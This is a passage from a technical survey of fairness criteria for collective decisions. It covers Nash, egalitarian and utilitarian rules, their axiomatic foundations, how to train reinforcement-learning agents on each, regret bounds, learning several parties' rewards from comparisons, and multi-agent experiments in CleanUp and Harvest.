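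Someone might think that each option in the table is fairer than the one above it. The last two options score the same on expected payoffs, and the first two score the same on realised payoffs, so neither score alone gives this ranking. Averaging the two scores does, with values of 0, 0.25 and 0.5. But the average still ranks a certain payoff of 0.3 for each agent above a coin toss for one prize, although both agents would prefer the coin toss.

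### Myerson's theorem on timing

Uncertainty can also come from outside, when the agents don't yet know which agreements will be possible. They can apply a rule now or wait until they find out. *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (Myerson, 1981) studies how the timing affects them.

Suppose the feasible set will be S with probability λ and T otherwise, and write F(S) for the point that the rule chooses from S. If the agents wait, their expected payoffs are λF(S) + (1 − λ)F(T). If they settle in advance, they agree on a plan that specifies one point in S and one in T. The expected payoffs of all such plans form the set λS + (1 − λ)T, to which they apply the same rule. Myerson considered convex sets with free disposal and two conditions on F:

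- *Linearity*: F(λS + (1 − λ)T) = λF(S) + (1 − λ)F(T), so timing makes no difference.
- *Concavity*: F(λS + (1 − λ)T) ≥ λF(S) + (1 − λ)F(T) for every agent, so nobody loses from settling in advance.

He proved that any rule satisfying linearity and Pareto optimality must be utilitarian, and that any rule satisfying concavity, Pareto optimality and contraction independence must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. Pareto optimality has to mean the weak version here, because equalising gains can leave an outcome where some agents could gain more without anyone else losing. Neither theorem assumes symmetry, so the utilitarian rules include those that maximise a sum with fixed weights, and the egalitarian rules include those that keep gains in fixed proportions.

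The theorem about linearity has a short proof. Any Pareto-optimal point of a convex set maximises some weighted sum of payoffs. By linearity, the average of F(S) and F(T) is Pareto optimal in the averaged set, so it maximises some weighted sum over that set. F(S) must maximise the same weighted sum in S, and F(T) must do so in T, since otherwise we could raise the weighted sum at the average by changing one of them. If S has a smooth boundary, F(S) maximises a weighted sum for only one ratio of weights. F(T) must then maximise the sum with those weights for every T, so the rule maximises the same weighted sum in every problem.

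The Nash rule is Pareto optimal and satisfies contraction independence, so it must violate concavity. Suppose that with probability 1/2 the agents have the usual choice between Bach and Stravinsky, and that otherwise the only concert is Mozart, worth 1 to agent 1 and 2 to agent 2. If they fail to agree, both get 0 in either case. If they plan to choose A with probability p when they have the choice, their expected payoffs are (1.5 + p, 2 − p/2).

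| Rule | Expected payoffs if they wait | Expected payoffs if they settle in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | (2.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 1.5) |
| Nash | (2, 1.75) | (2.5, 1.5) |
| Egalitarian, with equal gains | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.83, 1.83) |
| Leximin | (1.5, 2) | (1.83, 1.83) |

The Nash rule gives A an even chance whenever there is a choice if the agents wait, but it chooses A for certain if they settle in advance, because Mozart already favours agent 2 and Bach makes up for this. Agent 2 loses 0.25 by settling early. Leximin also fails the condition, since agent 2 loses about 0.17, so Myerson's result supports only the version of the egalitarian rule that requires equal gains.

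Defenders of the Nash rule can reply that settling early never hurts both agents. The agents could always adopt the plan they would have reached by waiting, so settling early can't lower the product of their expected gains. In the example, agent 1 gains 25 percent and agent 2 loses about 14 percent.

A better reply is that the example uses the wrong disagreement point. If either agent can refuse to settle early, failing to agree now means waiting, which gives expected payoffs of (2, 1.75). No plan makes both agents better off than this, so the Nash rule gives them the same expected payoffs and neither loses. The objection still holds if an arbitrator can impose an early settlement. Agent 1 would then press for an early decision and agent 2 for a late one, much like the dispute over the agenda in Kalai's argument from staged agreements.

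Defenders can also reject concavity because, together with the other two axioms, it leads to rules that compare the agents' payoffs at a fixed rate. Someone who thinks such comparisons are meaningless can't accept any of these rules. However, the Nash rule isn't the only alternative. The *relative utilitarian* rule, which is also scale invariant, divides each agent's gain by the largest gain that agent could get and maximises the total. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* (Baris, 2018) derives this rule from Nash's axioms by replacing contraction independence with a weaker form of linearity. Pivato shows in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* that, under certain assumptions about future problems, it gives everyone a higher expected payoff than any other scale-invariant rule.

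Peitler derives the same rule by requiring that lotteries never improve on the best certain outcome. An option that nobody chooses can still affect the result, as it can when we divide rewards by their range.

### Fairness at each step and over time

When agents share many decisions, a designer must also choose whether to make each decision fair or only their combined effect. Hall and colleagues give the example of two agents who must do a job twice. An agent who does the job alone bears a cost of 10, and the other bears none. If they share the job, each bears a cost of 8. Subtracting each cost from 10 gives payoffs of 0 and 10 when one agent does the job alone, and 2 each when they share it.

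The table shows the egalitarian score of four policies. The scores for each round are added over the two rounds.

| Policy | Each round, expected | Each round, realised | Both rounds together, expected | Both rounds together, realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share the job both times | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Take turns | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a new coin each time | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Toss one coin for who goes first, then take turns | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

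Taking turns gives each agent a total of 10, compared with 4 from sharing. But if we require equal realised payoffs in each round, sharing is the best policy, even though it leaves both agents worse off overall. Tossing a new coin each time does as well as any policy on expected payoffs, but half the time the same agent does both jobs. Only realised totals distinguish this policy from tossing one coin for who goes first and then taking turns. In every column, the product of payoffs ranks the four policies in the same order as the minimum does.

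Policies that equalise realised totals are harder to compute because an agent may need to remember who did the job last time. In Fan and colleagues' example, an AI assistant that buys dessert for a household should take into account whose favourite it bought in previous weeks.

Over many rounds, luck tends to even out. With a new coin toss each round, the worse-off agent averages 2.5 per round over two rounds and about 4.6 over a hundred, approaching the expected 5. But if a single toss decides who does the job forever, one agent gets 0 every round, even though each expected 5 per round before the toss. Discounting also makes the order of payoffs matter. If γ is 0.9 and the agents take turns indefinitely, the one who works first gets 10 percent less in total than the other.

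Hall and colleagues compared the four criteria in a simulation of a bus operator dividing four spare buses between a city and a suburb over seven days. The aim was to maximise the smaller of the two areas' savings in waiting time. Equalising realised savings every day left both areas with smaller total savings than the other criteria did. Policies based on expected savings sent more buses to the city on busy days and compensated the suburb on quieter ones. This worked well in a typical week but left a large gap between the two areas' savings when every day was busy. A policy based on realised totals took account of past savings and made the gap much smaller in both cases.

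Fairness over time depends on whether planned compensation arrives. In another simulation, of households on a power grid, an egalitarian controller planned to leave one household without grid power at first and make up for it later. But the controller carried out only the first step of each plan before making a new one, and each new plan could postpone the compensation again. When Hall and colleagues reduced the capacity of some power lines, the egalitarian plan spread the cost across all the households. In operation, however, the egalitarian controller imposed a larger cost on the worst-hit household than a utilitarian controller did, and the total cost was 13 percent higher.

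## Training agents on either objective

A program can learn to act on behalf of several agents. At each step, the environment is in some *state*, such as the positions of a fleet of taxis. The program's policy chooses an action, each agent receives its own reward, and the environment moves to a new state, possibly at random. In most of the research, one central program chooses all the actions. The goal of training is to raise the welfare calculated from the agents' expected total rewards.

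### The two gradients

A policy is usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers. The *gradient* of agent i's payoff, written ∇uᵢ, lists how fast that payoff changes as each number changes. A program can estimate it by running the policy, recording which actions came before high rewards for agent i, and working out which changes to the numbers would make those actions more likely.

The chain rule of calculus turns these separate gradients into the gradient of each objective:

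- Nash: ∇u₁/(u₁ − d₁) + … + ∇uₙ/(uₙ − dₙ)
- Egalitarian: ∇u_w, where w is the agent with the smallest gain
- Utilitarian: ∇u₁ + … + ∇uₙ

The Nash formula comes from differentiating the sum of the logarithms of the gains. *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ju, Ghosh and Shroff, 2023) does the same with raw payoffs in place of gains.

Suppose the policy in the concert game is a fair coin, so the gains are (3, 1.5). Its only adjustable number is p, the probability of outcome A. Raising p increases agent 1's payoff at a rate of 2 and lowers agent 2's at a rate of 1. The table shows one update, in which p changes by 0.1 times the slope.

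| Objective | Weights on the two agents | Slope | New p | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 and 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.6 | (3.2, 1.4) |
| Nash | 1/3 and 2/3 | 2/3 − 2/3 = 0 | 0.5 | (3, 1.5) |
| Egalitarian | 0 and 1 | −1 | 0.4 | (2.8, 1.6) |

The Nash update does not change the coin's probability because the coin is already the lottery with the highest Nash welfare. If training had reached only p = 1/4, where the gains are (2.5, 1.75), the slope would be 2/2.5 − 1/1.75, or about 0.23, and the update would increase p.

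The Nash rule's updates are also scale-invariant, because multiplying an agent's rewards by 10 multiplies both its gradient and its gain by 10.

A program could also differentiate the product itself. With two agents this gives 1.5∇u₁ + 3∇u₂, which has the same direction as the Nash formula and is 4.5 times as long. With twenty agents whose gains are all 0.1, however, each weight would be 0.1¹⁹ and training would make almost no progress, a problem that taking the logarithm avoids.

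### Small gains, ties and noisy estimates

The weights in the Nash formula have no upper limit. An agent with a gain of 0.001 gets a weight of 1,000, so a small error in its estimated gradient can outweigh the other agents' gradients. If the gain is negative, the weight is also negative, and the update pushes that agent's payoff down further.

The usual remedy is to replace every denominator below ε with ε, so that no weight can exceed 1/ε or become negative. This replacement should apply only to the denominators, because raising an agent's gain itself to ε would remove that agent from the update.

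Fan and colleagues instead add a small constant λ to each payoff inside the logarithm. This keeps the formula defined when a payoff is zero, but λ is also an offset, so it pushes the choice towards the utilitarian one.

Large and changeable weights can also interfere with standard training methods. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) clips its training objective to limit how much an update can gain by changing the policy. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that several nonlinear objectives, including one with Nash-style weights, made PPO unstable because they broke the assumptions behind this clipping. Those Nash-style weights depended on the rewards expected from the current state onwards, so they could vary within an episode. The chain rule instead gives each agent one weight for the whole update, based on its payoff from the start of the episode.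 The instability is therefore stronger evidence against that implementation than against the Nash objective.

The egalitarian update can keep overshooting a point where the agents' payoffs are equal. In the version of the concert game where A is (4, 3) and B is (2, 6), this point is p = 0.8. Below it, agent 1 is worse off and the slope of the lower payoff is 2. Above it, agent 2 is worse off and the slope is −3. With the same step size as before, a program that starts at p = 0.75 moves to 0.95, 0.65, 0.85, 0.55 and back to 0.75, and it can repeat this cycle forever. Shrinking the steps over time prevents this.

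A *soft minimum* smooths out the tie instead. It equals

−(1/β) log(e^(−βg₁) + … + e^(−βgₙ)),

where gᵢ is agent i's gain, and it weights each agent's gradient in proportion to e^(−βgᵢ). For gains of (3, 1.5) and β = 1, the weights are about 0.18 and 0.82. The soft minimum lies below the true minimum by at most log(n)/β, so a large β gives a closer approximation but a sharper bend at the tie. In the example, training ends at p = 0.72 when β is 1 and at 0.79 when β is 10.

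Noise in the estimated gains causes a subtler error. Suppose agent 2's true gain is 1.5 and the estimate is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The correct Nash weight is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, but the estimated weight is 1/1 or 1/2, which averages 0.75. At the fair coin, the update would push p downwards on average, although p is already at its best value. Dividing by an estimated payoff also biases Ju and colleagues' estimate of the Nash gradient, which they describe as unbiased.

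Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how this bias affects the number of samples needed. If the slopes of the welfare function change at a limited rate, averaging B runs of the policy makes the bias shrink in proportion to 1/√B. Earlier methods therefore needed very large batches, and the number of samples needed to get within ε of the best welfare grew as 1/ε⁴, so halving the permitted error required 16 times as much data. *Variance Reduced Policy Gradient Method for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already improved on an earlier method's bound by a factor of M/ε for M objectives.

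Ganesh and Aggarwal reduced the growth to 1/ε², the best possible rate even for a single reward. Their method mostly uses small batches. With probability 1/2^q, it draws 2^q runs, subtracts the weights computed from the first half from the weights computed from all of them, and multiplies the difference by 2^q. On average, these corrections add up to the result of one very large batch, while the expected number of runs grows only with the logarithm of that batch's size.

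This device is unnecessary if the welfare function is smooth enough, because the bias of the simple estimate already falls as 1/B. Nash welfare is smooth enough if every agent's payoff stays above some positive floor. The plain minimum is not, because its slope jumps at ties, but the soft minimum is.

### Why planning one step at a time fails

Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on the *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of a state as the best available sum of the immediate reward and the value of what follows. A program can therefore find the best action in each state by working backwards from the end. This method works for the utilitarian rule because the program can add the agents' rewards at each step into a single reward. The egalitarian rule uses the minimum of the agents' total rewards, and the Nash rule uses their product. Neither is a sum of per-step rewards, so the method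 does not work for them.

Suppose a fair coin sends two agents into one of two rooms. In the left room they get (0, 4) whatever they do. In the right room they choose between Bach, which pays (4, 1), and Stravinsky, which pays (2, 2). Over both rooms, Bach gives expected payoffs of (2, 2.5) and Stravinsky gives (1, 3), so both rules choose Bach. If the left room pays (4, 0) instead, the expected payoffs are (4, 0.5) with Bach and (3, 1) with Stravinsky, so both rules choose Stravinsky. The best action in the right room depends on the payoffs in the left one, even though the agents never visit both. A program that works backwards from the end of the right room can't take this into account.

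The solution is to choose *state-action frequencies* instead of actions. Write q_h(s, a) for the probability that the environment is in state s at step h and the policy takes action a. Agent i's payoff is then

uᵢ = the sum over all h, s and a of q_h(s, a) × rᵢ(s, a),

which is linear in the frequencies. The frequencies must not be negative, and the probability of being in a state must equal the probability of having moved there from the previous step. These conditions are linear too.

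In the first version of the example, let x be the probability of reaching the right room and choosing Bach, and y the probability of reaching it and choosing Stravinsky. Then x + y = 1/2, and the payoffs are 4x + 2y and 2 + x + 2y. Maximising the smaller payoff is a linear program that finds the largest number v such that every agent's payoff is at least v. Maximising the sum of logarithms is a convex problem. In both cases any local maximum is also a global one, and standard software can find it efficiently. The policy should then take action a in state s with probability q_h(s, a) divided by the total frequency of s at that step.

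The same problem is not convex in the policy's own probabilities, because the probability of a reward that depends on two choices is the product of the probabilities of those choices. The best policy may also have to randomise, as the fair coin does, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning always has a best policy that doesn't. Large problems still require gradient methods because they have too many frequencies to work with directly. A task with 100 steps, 10,000 states and 5 actions has 5 million.

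### A uniqueness theorem for policies

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, asked which welfare function a program should use to compare policies. They consider tasks with a fixed number of steps and n agents whose rewards at each step lie between 0 and 1, and they propose four axioms:

- *Pareto optimality*: a policy ranks higher if it gives some agent more and no agent less.
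- *Ratio independence*: if moving from one policy to another multiplies each agent's payoff by the same factor as moving between a second pair of policies, both pairs must be ranked the same way, even if the rewards are different.
- *Anonymity*: relabelling the agents changes nothing.
- *Continuity*: if policy 2 ranks between policies 1 and 3, some mixture of the state-action frequencies of 1 and 3 ranks level with it.

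They mix frequencies instead of the policies themselves because payoffs are not linear in the policy.

They prove that if every state offers at least four actions, any measure satisfying all four axioms ranks policies by the product of payoffs. The proof adapts Kaneko and Nakamura's. For any two lists of payoffs, Mandal and Gan construct rewards under which always taking one action produces the first list and always taking another produces the second. The measure therefore ranks lists of payoffs as well as policies. They use continuity to represent this ranking by a function, then show that the function can depend only on the product.

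The ratio axiom does most of the work. Moving from (2, 2) to (4, 1) doubles agent 1's payoff and halves agent 2's, and so does moving from (1, 4) to (2, 2). The egalitarian rule ranks the first move as a loss and the second as an improvement, so it violates the axiom. Generalised Gini rules violate it as well. The minimum also fails Pareto optimality because it ignores gains to better-off agents. (The product has the same defect when someone gets nothing, since it ranks (0, 1) level with (0, 2), so the theorem makes best sense for positive payoffs.)

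An egalitarian has no reason to accept the ratio axiom, which rules out comparing one agent's payoff with another's. The axiom also requires a meaningful zero point, because adding a constant to payoffs changes the ratios between them. Mandal and Gan measure payoffs from zero reward at every step, which is a benchmark even though they don't present it as one.

Restricting rewards to between 0 and 1 can introduce a poor benchmark. For example, if a task has 100 steps and penalties between −1 and 0, a designer might meet the restriction by adding 1 to each agent's reward at every step. Total penalties of 10 and 20 then become payoffs of 90 and 80, and the Nash rule behaves almost like the utilitarian one.

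Mandal and Gan also prove that the Nash policy gives each agent at least 1/n of what it would get under the egalitarian policy, provided that some policy gives everyone a positive payoff. Let uᵢ be the payoffs under the Nash policy and yᵢ those under any other. Moving slightly from the first towards the second can't raise the sum of logarithms, so the percentage changes can't have a positive total:

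(y₁ − u₁)/u₁ + … + (yₙ − uₙ)/uₙ ≤ 0.

Hence y₁/u₁ + … + yₙ/uₙ ≤ n. No term is negative, so each is at most n, which means uᵢ is at least yᵢ/n. This holds for any policy y, so each agent gets at least 1/n of the most it could get under any policy.

Mandal and Gan show that the bound is tight. Suppose one outcome gives each of two agents 1, and another gives agent 1 nothing and agent 2 1000. The egalitarian rule selects the first outcome. The Nash rule selects each with probability of about one half, so agent 1 expects about 0.5, half its egalitarian payoff, and agent 2 expects about 500. With a hundred agents, the bound guarantees only 1 percent of the egalitarian payoff. The egalitarian policy has no similar guarantee relative to the Nash payoff, since in the two-agent example it gives agent 2 only 0.2 percent of that payoff.

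### Learning in an unknown environment

A program that isn't given a model of how actions change the state has to learn this by acting, and some of its early policies will be poor. The total welfare lost this way is called *regret*, and it equals the best policy's welfare minus that of the policy used, summed over all episodes.

Mandal and Gan's algorithm is optimistic. Before each episode, it picks the policy and environment that together give the highest welfare, among all environments consistent with the data so far. If the actual welfare is lower than predicted, the episode supplies data that rule that environment out. The table gives the regret over T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

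| Objective | Upper bound for the algorithm | Lower bound for any algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | n·H^(n+1)·S·√(AT) | n·(H/2)^n·√(SAT) |
| Egalitarian | H²·S·√(AT) | √(HSAT) |
| Generalised Gini | H²·S·√(AT) | √(HSAT) |

All the upper bounds grow with √T, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. But the Nash bounds grow exponentially with the number of agents, while the egalitarian bounds don't depend on that number.

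This difference comes largely from the units. The product of n payoffs can be as large as Hⁿ, while the minimum can't exceed H. If we divide each upper bound by the largest possible welfare, the Nash bound is only n times the egalitarian one. The exponent still matters if the achievable product is far below Hⁿ. For example, if the best policy gives everyone H/10, dividing the Nash bound by the welfare that policy achieves, instead of by Hⁿ, gives a result 10ⁿ times larger.

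Ju and colleagues measured regret in the sum of logarithms instead, and their bound grows only linearly with the number of agents. But they have to assume that every agent's payoff is at least some positive ε, and the bound is proportional to 1/ε. Their algorithm solves a convex problem with finitely many variables before each episode, whereas Mandal and Gan's planning problem has infinitely many variables and requires a more elaborate method.

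Nash welfare can also be written a third way, as the geometric mean of the payoffs. Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024), in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*, studied this form in *bandit* problems, where there is a single state and the program repeatedly chooses among several actions. Earlier work had achieved regret of order √T over T rounds for the product. Zhang and colleagues proved that the best possible order for the geometric mean of N agents' payoffs is T^((N−1)/N). With ten agents and a million rounds, that is about 250,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

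The geometric mean rises steeply near zero. Suppose nine agents get 1 and the tenth gets either 0 or 0.001. The product changes by only 0.001, but the geometric mean jumps from 0 to 0.5, so a tiny error in the tenth agent's payoff can lower the geometric mean by 0.5. The product, its logarithm and the geometric mean all have the same best policy, but how hard that policy seems to learn depends on which of them the researcher uses to measure failure.

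For the egalitarian rule, Mandal and Gan improved their bound by a factor of H under a weaker notion of regret, which is based on each agent's total over all episodes and so allows agents to take turns. Their second algorithm uses the fact that the lowest payoff equals the smallest possible weighted average of the payoffs. One program puts more weight on agents that have fallen behind, and another applies ordinary reinforcement learning to the weighted sum of rewards, so neither has to plan for a nonlinear objective.

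The egalitarian bounds are independent of the number of agents only if the number of actions is too. When each of n agents has its own A actions, there are Aⁿ joint actions, so ten agents with five actions each have almost 10 million. Mandal and Gan note that computation and regret are then exponential in n unless the rewards have special structure.

The egalitarian objective can also be harder to learn than Nash welfare. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025) treats each round as a different agent, as when a clinic gives each new patient one of several treatments. Its algorithm achieves the best possible order of regret for Nash welfare. For power means, however, the bound weakens as the exponent becomes more negative, and it guarantees nothing in the egalitarian limit. With five treatments and an exponent of −10, the bound becomes informative only after roughly a billion patients.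 The clinic has to give some patients inferior treatments before it can tell which treatments are inferior, and because egalitarian welfare depends only on the worst-off patient, better outcomes for later patients can't make up for this.

Two results from 2026 suggest that having many agents need not greatly increase the data needed for training. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that learning a good policy for each of M reward functions takes at most about log M times as much data as learning one. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (Wang, 2026) covers every weighted average of m known reward functions at once, assuming a simulator that can try any action in any state. The data requirement grows by a factor of min(S, 1 + log m), so a thousand reward functions need at most about eight times as much data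 as one.

These results cover single rewards and weighted averages, so they don't directly replace Mandal and Gan's bounds. They are relevant to the egalitarian rule because the largest achievable minimum equals the best weighted average under the least favourable weights, so accurate estimates for all weights would determine that minimum to the same accuracy. The Nash rule has no equally direct link, because it is more sensitive to errors when an agent's value is near zero.

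### Training on realised payoffs

All these guarantees concern expected payoffs. Fan and colleagues prefer to judge the outcome of each episode, and they proved that maximising the average Nash welfare realised in each episode is much harder. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get arbitrarily close to the best policy, even when nothing in the environment is random and all the rewards are known.

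Their proof turns the division of indivisible goods into a reinforcement-learning task. Each state presents one item, and each action gives it to one user, who receives its value as a reward. At the end of the episode, each user's total reward is the value of their bundle. A nearly optimal policy would therefore give a nearly optimal division, which computer scientists already knew was intractable to find. The version that uses expected payoffs avoids this difficulty because a policy can in effect give a user half an item by giving that user a 50 percent chance of it.

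Maximizing egalitarian welfare is also intractable. Even when two users agree on the value of every item, finding the division that gives the worse-off user the most value would settle whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal totals, which is a standard intractable problem.

The program also needs memory to maximise the average welfare of realised payoffs. Suppose chance gives one of two users a reward of 1, and the program then chooses who receives another. A policy that ignores the first step leaves one user with nothing half the time, so its average Nash welfare is at most 1/2. A policy that remembers the first step can always give the second reward to the other user, which achieves a welfare of 1. In Fan and colleagues' version with n users, a policy without memory can't do better than 1/n.

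One solution is to make each agent's accumulated reward part of the state. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for generalised Gini welfare and defines the reward at each step as the resulting increase in welfare. These increases add up to the welfare of the whole episode, so the Bellman equation applies again. The next unit should go to agent 2 if the totals so far are (10, 2) and to agent 1 if they are (2, 10), and these are now different states. The drawback is a much larger state space, which grows by a factor of 10 billion if each of five agents' totals can take 100 values.

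Fan and colleagues' algorithm, *Welfare Q-Learning*, avoids this expansion. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table of the expected future reward for each action in each state. In Welfare Q-Learning, each table entry holds a separate number for each agent. To choose an action, the program adds each agent's expected future reward to what that agent has already received in the episode, then takes the action whose totals give the highest welfare. To update the table, it uses the action in the next state whose expected future rewards alone give the highest welfare.

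Fan and colleagues claim that the table always converges, arguing that each update brings any two tables closer together. The concert game is a counterexample to that step. Suppose two tables agree that Stravinsky is worth (2, 2), but one puts Bach at (4, 1.01) and the other at (4, 0.99). The product is higher for Bach in the first table and for Stravinsky in the second. Agent 1's entries in the two tables were identical, but the next update moves them towards numbers that differ by 2γ. The algorithm may still converge in practice, but this argument doesn't prove it. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that even a converged table may not give the best policy.

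### Learning several parties' rewards from comparisons

In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, the revised version of their work on multi-party feedback, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) study how to learn unknown rewards from a fixed set of comparisons when the developer knows which party made each one. A party may be a person or a group.

In their first example, half the population gives answers A, B and C rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 1/2 and 1. If the developer pools the comparisons without the labels, each answer beats each of the others half the time, so the developer can't tell from the data that B is a compromise. With a separate reward for each party, B scores higher than A and C under both the egalitarian and Nash rules.

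Learning every party's reward separately could take a lot of data. Zhong and colleagues assume that each reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the question and answer, and that the parties' weights are all combinations of the same r underlying patterns, with r much smaller than d. Their algorithm has two stages:

1. It fits the shared patterns and each party's combination of them to all the comparisons together, and draws a confidence region around each party's estimated weights.
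2. For every policy, it computes the lowest welfare that any rewards in those regions would produce, and it selects the policy for which this figure is highest.

Unlike Mandal and Gan's algorithm, the second stage is pessimistic. A program that can't collect more data can't correct a mistake, so it should avoid answers that only might be good.

With M parties and n comparisons from each, the welfare of the chosen policy falls short of the best by at most a constant times

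C* × √((r² + d·r²·log(d)/M + log(M/δ))/n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. The factor C* is large when the comparisons say little about the answers that the best policy would give. If there are 1,000 features, 3 patterns and 1,000 parties, the first two terms come to about 70, whereas fitting each party separately would put roughly 1,000 in their place. Zhong and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than the order of C* × √(r/n), which leaves a gap that they couldn't close.

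The bound has the same form for the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian rules. If each party's estimated payoff is off by at most e, so are the average and the minimum. The geometric mean can be off by more, but only by a limited factor, because adding the constant C₀ to all rewards keeps every payoff away from zero. For instance, when payoffs lie between 1 and 3, a small error can grow at most about threefold. Under all three rules, the error in welfare therefore shrinks at the same rate as the error in the estimated rewards as data accumulate.

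The result is weaker for the Nash rule than it appears. If the original rewards range from −1 to 1, adding C₀ = 2 shifts the range to 1 to 3. Adding C₀ = 1.01 instead allows payoffs as low as 0.01, which can increase the constant hidden in the bound about a hundredfold. A large C₀ makes the Nash objective easy to learn partly by making it resemble the utilitarian one. C* also depends on the best policy, which differs between the rules, so the same data may work well for one rule and badly for another.

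The guarantees cover only policies that give a fixed answer to each question, so such a policy can't settle a single dispute like the concert game by tossing a coin. This matters less for a model that answers many questions, because it can favour one party on some and another on others. Finding the best policy is a more practical obstacle. In a simulation with 24 parties, Zhong and colleagues compared all 729 possible policies, but comparing every policy would be impossible for a language model. Their method came closer to the best Nash welfare than fitting the parties separately or pooling their comparisons, both when each party supplied at least 150 comparisons and when each supplied at least 3,000.

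The method assumes that parties report their preferences honestly. Zhong and colleagues cite later work by Kleine Buening and colleagues, who showed that a party can sometimes gain by misreporting its preferences under this kind of rule. The method also assumes that a reward can represent each party's preferences. If a party prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no rewards can reproduce its choices, so there are no payoffs to multiply or compare. In that case, Zhong and colleagues average the parties' margins of preference between each pair of answers and look for a lottery over answers that no other lottery beats on average. This gives every party's margin equal weight, so it resembles the utilitarian rule more than the Nash or egalitarian rule.

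## Experiments with agents trained on fair objectives

Researchers have tested fair objectives mostly on two simulated games. In *CleanUp*, agents move around a grid and score a point for each apple they pick. Apples grow only while a nearby river is clean, and an agent can't pick apples while it cleans. In *Harvest*, also called Common Harvest, apples grow back faster where more of them remain, so agents that pick every apple they find soon run out. Each agent scores highest if the others do the cleaning in *CleanUp* or leave apples unpicked in *Harvest*.

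Instead of one central program, each agent in these experiments usually has its own policy, and all the policies learn at once.

### Nash welfare against summed reward

The usual way to make such agents cooperate is to train all of them on the sum of their rewards. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, questioned this practice. They had each agent i maximise

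log uᵢ + a × (the sum of log uⱼ over all the other agents),

where a is the agent's *altruism level*. At a = 0 each agent cares only about itself. At a = 1 they all maximise the sum of the logarithms, which is Nash welfare with zero reward as the benchmark.

Taking the logarithm of payoffs lowers the altruism needed for cooperation. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 3, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. With plain payoffs, a player has no reason to abandon mutual cooperation if 3 + 3a ≥ 4 + a, so a, the weight on the other player's payoff, must be at least 0.5. With logarithms, the threshold falls to log(4/3)/log 3, or about 0.26, because defecting raises the defector's payoff by a third but cuts the other player's by two-thirds. Like Nash welfare in general, this result depends on where the payoff scale places zero. Adding 10 to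 every payoff raises the threshold to 0.44. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium at a = 0.26, so the agents must still learn to leave it.

Xu, Braud and colleagues then trained two teams of seven agents in CleanUp, one on the Nash objective (a = 1) and the other on the summed reward, with episodes of 100 steps. Both teams used MAPPO, a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation. By the end of training, the Nash team picked about 120 apples per episode and the other team about 40. All seven Nash agents picked similar numbers, so the worst-off can't have been far below the average of 17. In the team trained on the sum, only two agents learned to harvest, and the rest cleaned the river or did nothing. That team's Gini index was near 0.8, where 0 means everyone gets the same and 0.86 is the maximum for seven agents.

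This result is not evidence against the utilitarian rule. The Nash team reached a total of 120 apples, so the agents trained on the sum, which picked fewer, failed to maximise it. Xu and colleagues suggest that an agent with a summed reward struggles to learn which of its own actions helped, because it also collects points for apples that others pick. The Nash weights shrink the signals from successful harvesters, which gives an agent with few apples a strong incentive to look for more.

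The Nash team probably fell short of its objective too. When the researchers varied a, the total was highest at a = 0.7, and the full Nash objective produced the worst total and the worst Gini index. Agents that gave extra weight to their own payoffs seem to have learned better policies, even when judged by the group's results.

A few months later, Xu, Braud and their two colleagues repeated the comparison with stronger learning algorithms in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026). They used HATRPO and HAPPO, which update the agents one after another so that each can take account of the changes the previous ones have just made. They trained teams on alpha-fairness with α at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and compared them with teams trained by the same methods on the summed reward. They added 0.1 to every payoff to keep the formulas defined, so α = 1 is Nash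 welfare with a small offset.

In Harvest, the fair teams picked slightly more apples than the teams trained on the sum and shared them more evenly. In CleanUp they again shared more evenly, but the threefold difference had disappeared and their advantage in total apples was minimal. The better baseline is the most likely explanation for this change, but episodes were also five times as long as in the first study, so we can't be sure that it explains all of it.

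In theory, the new methods guarantee that no update lowers the team's objective and that the policies approach a point where no agent could raise it by changing its policy alone. That point may not be the best one. Suppose Stravinsky gave each agent 3 in the concert game and both agents had settled on Bach. The product would be 4 when it could be 9, but if either agent switched alone, both would get 0. In practice, the guarantee brought little visible benefit. The earlier Nash method, which lacks it, appeared to beat the new algorithms in CleanUp. In Harvest, the earlier method matched HATRPO, and its agents picked more apples than HAPPO's but shared them less evenly.

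Higher values of α usually gave more equal results until training became unstable. If one agent expects 10 apples and another expects none, then with the offset of 0.1 the second agent's signal gets about 10 times the weight of the first's when α is 0.5, about 100 times when α is 1, and about 1,000 times when α is 1.5. The whole team's training then depends mainly on the noisy estimates of whichever agent is learning worst. For α = 1.5 in CleanUp, Xu and colleagues limited each HATRPO update to a tenth of the usual change in policy, and the HAPPO team had sharp drops in its harvest. This instability matters for the egalitarian rule because that rule is the limit of the family as α grows.

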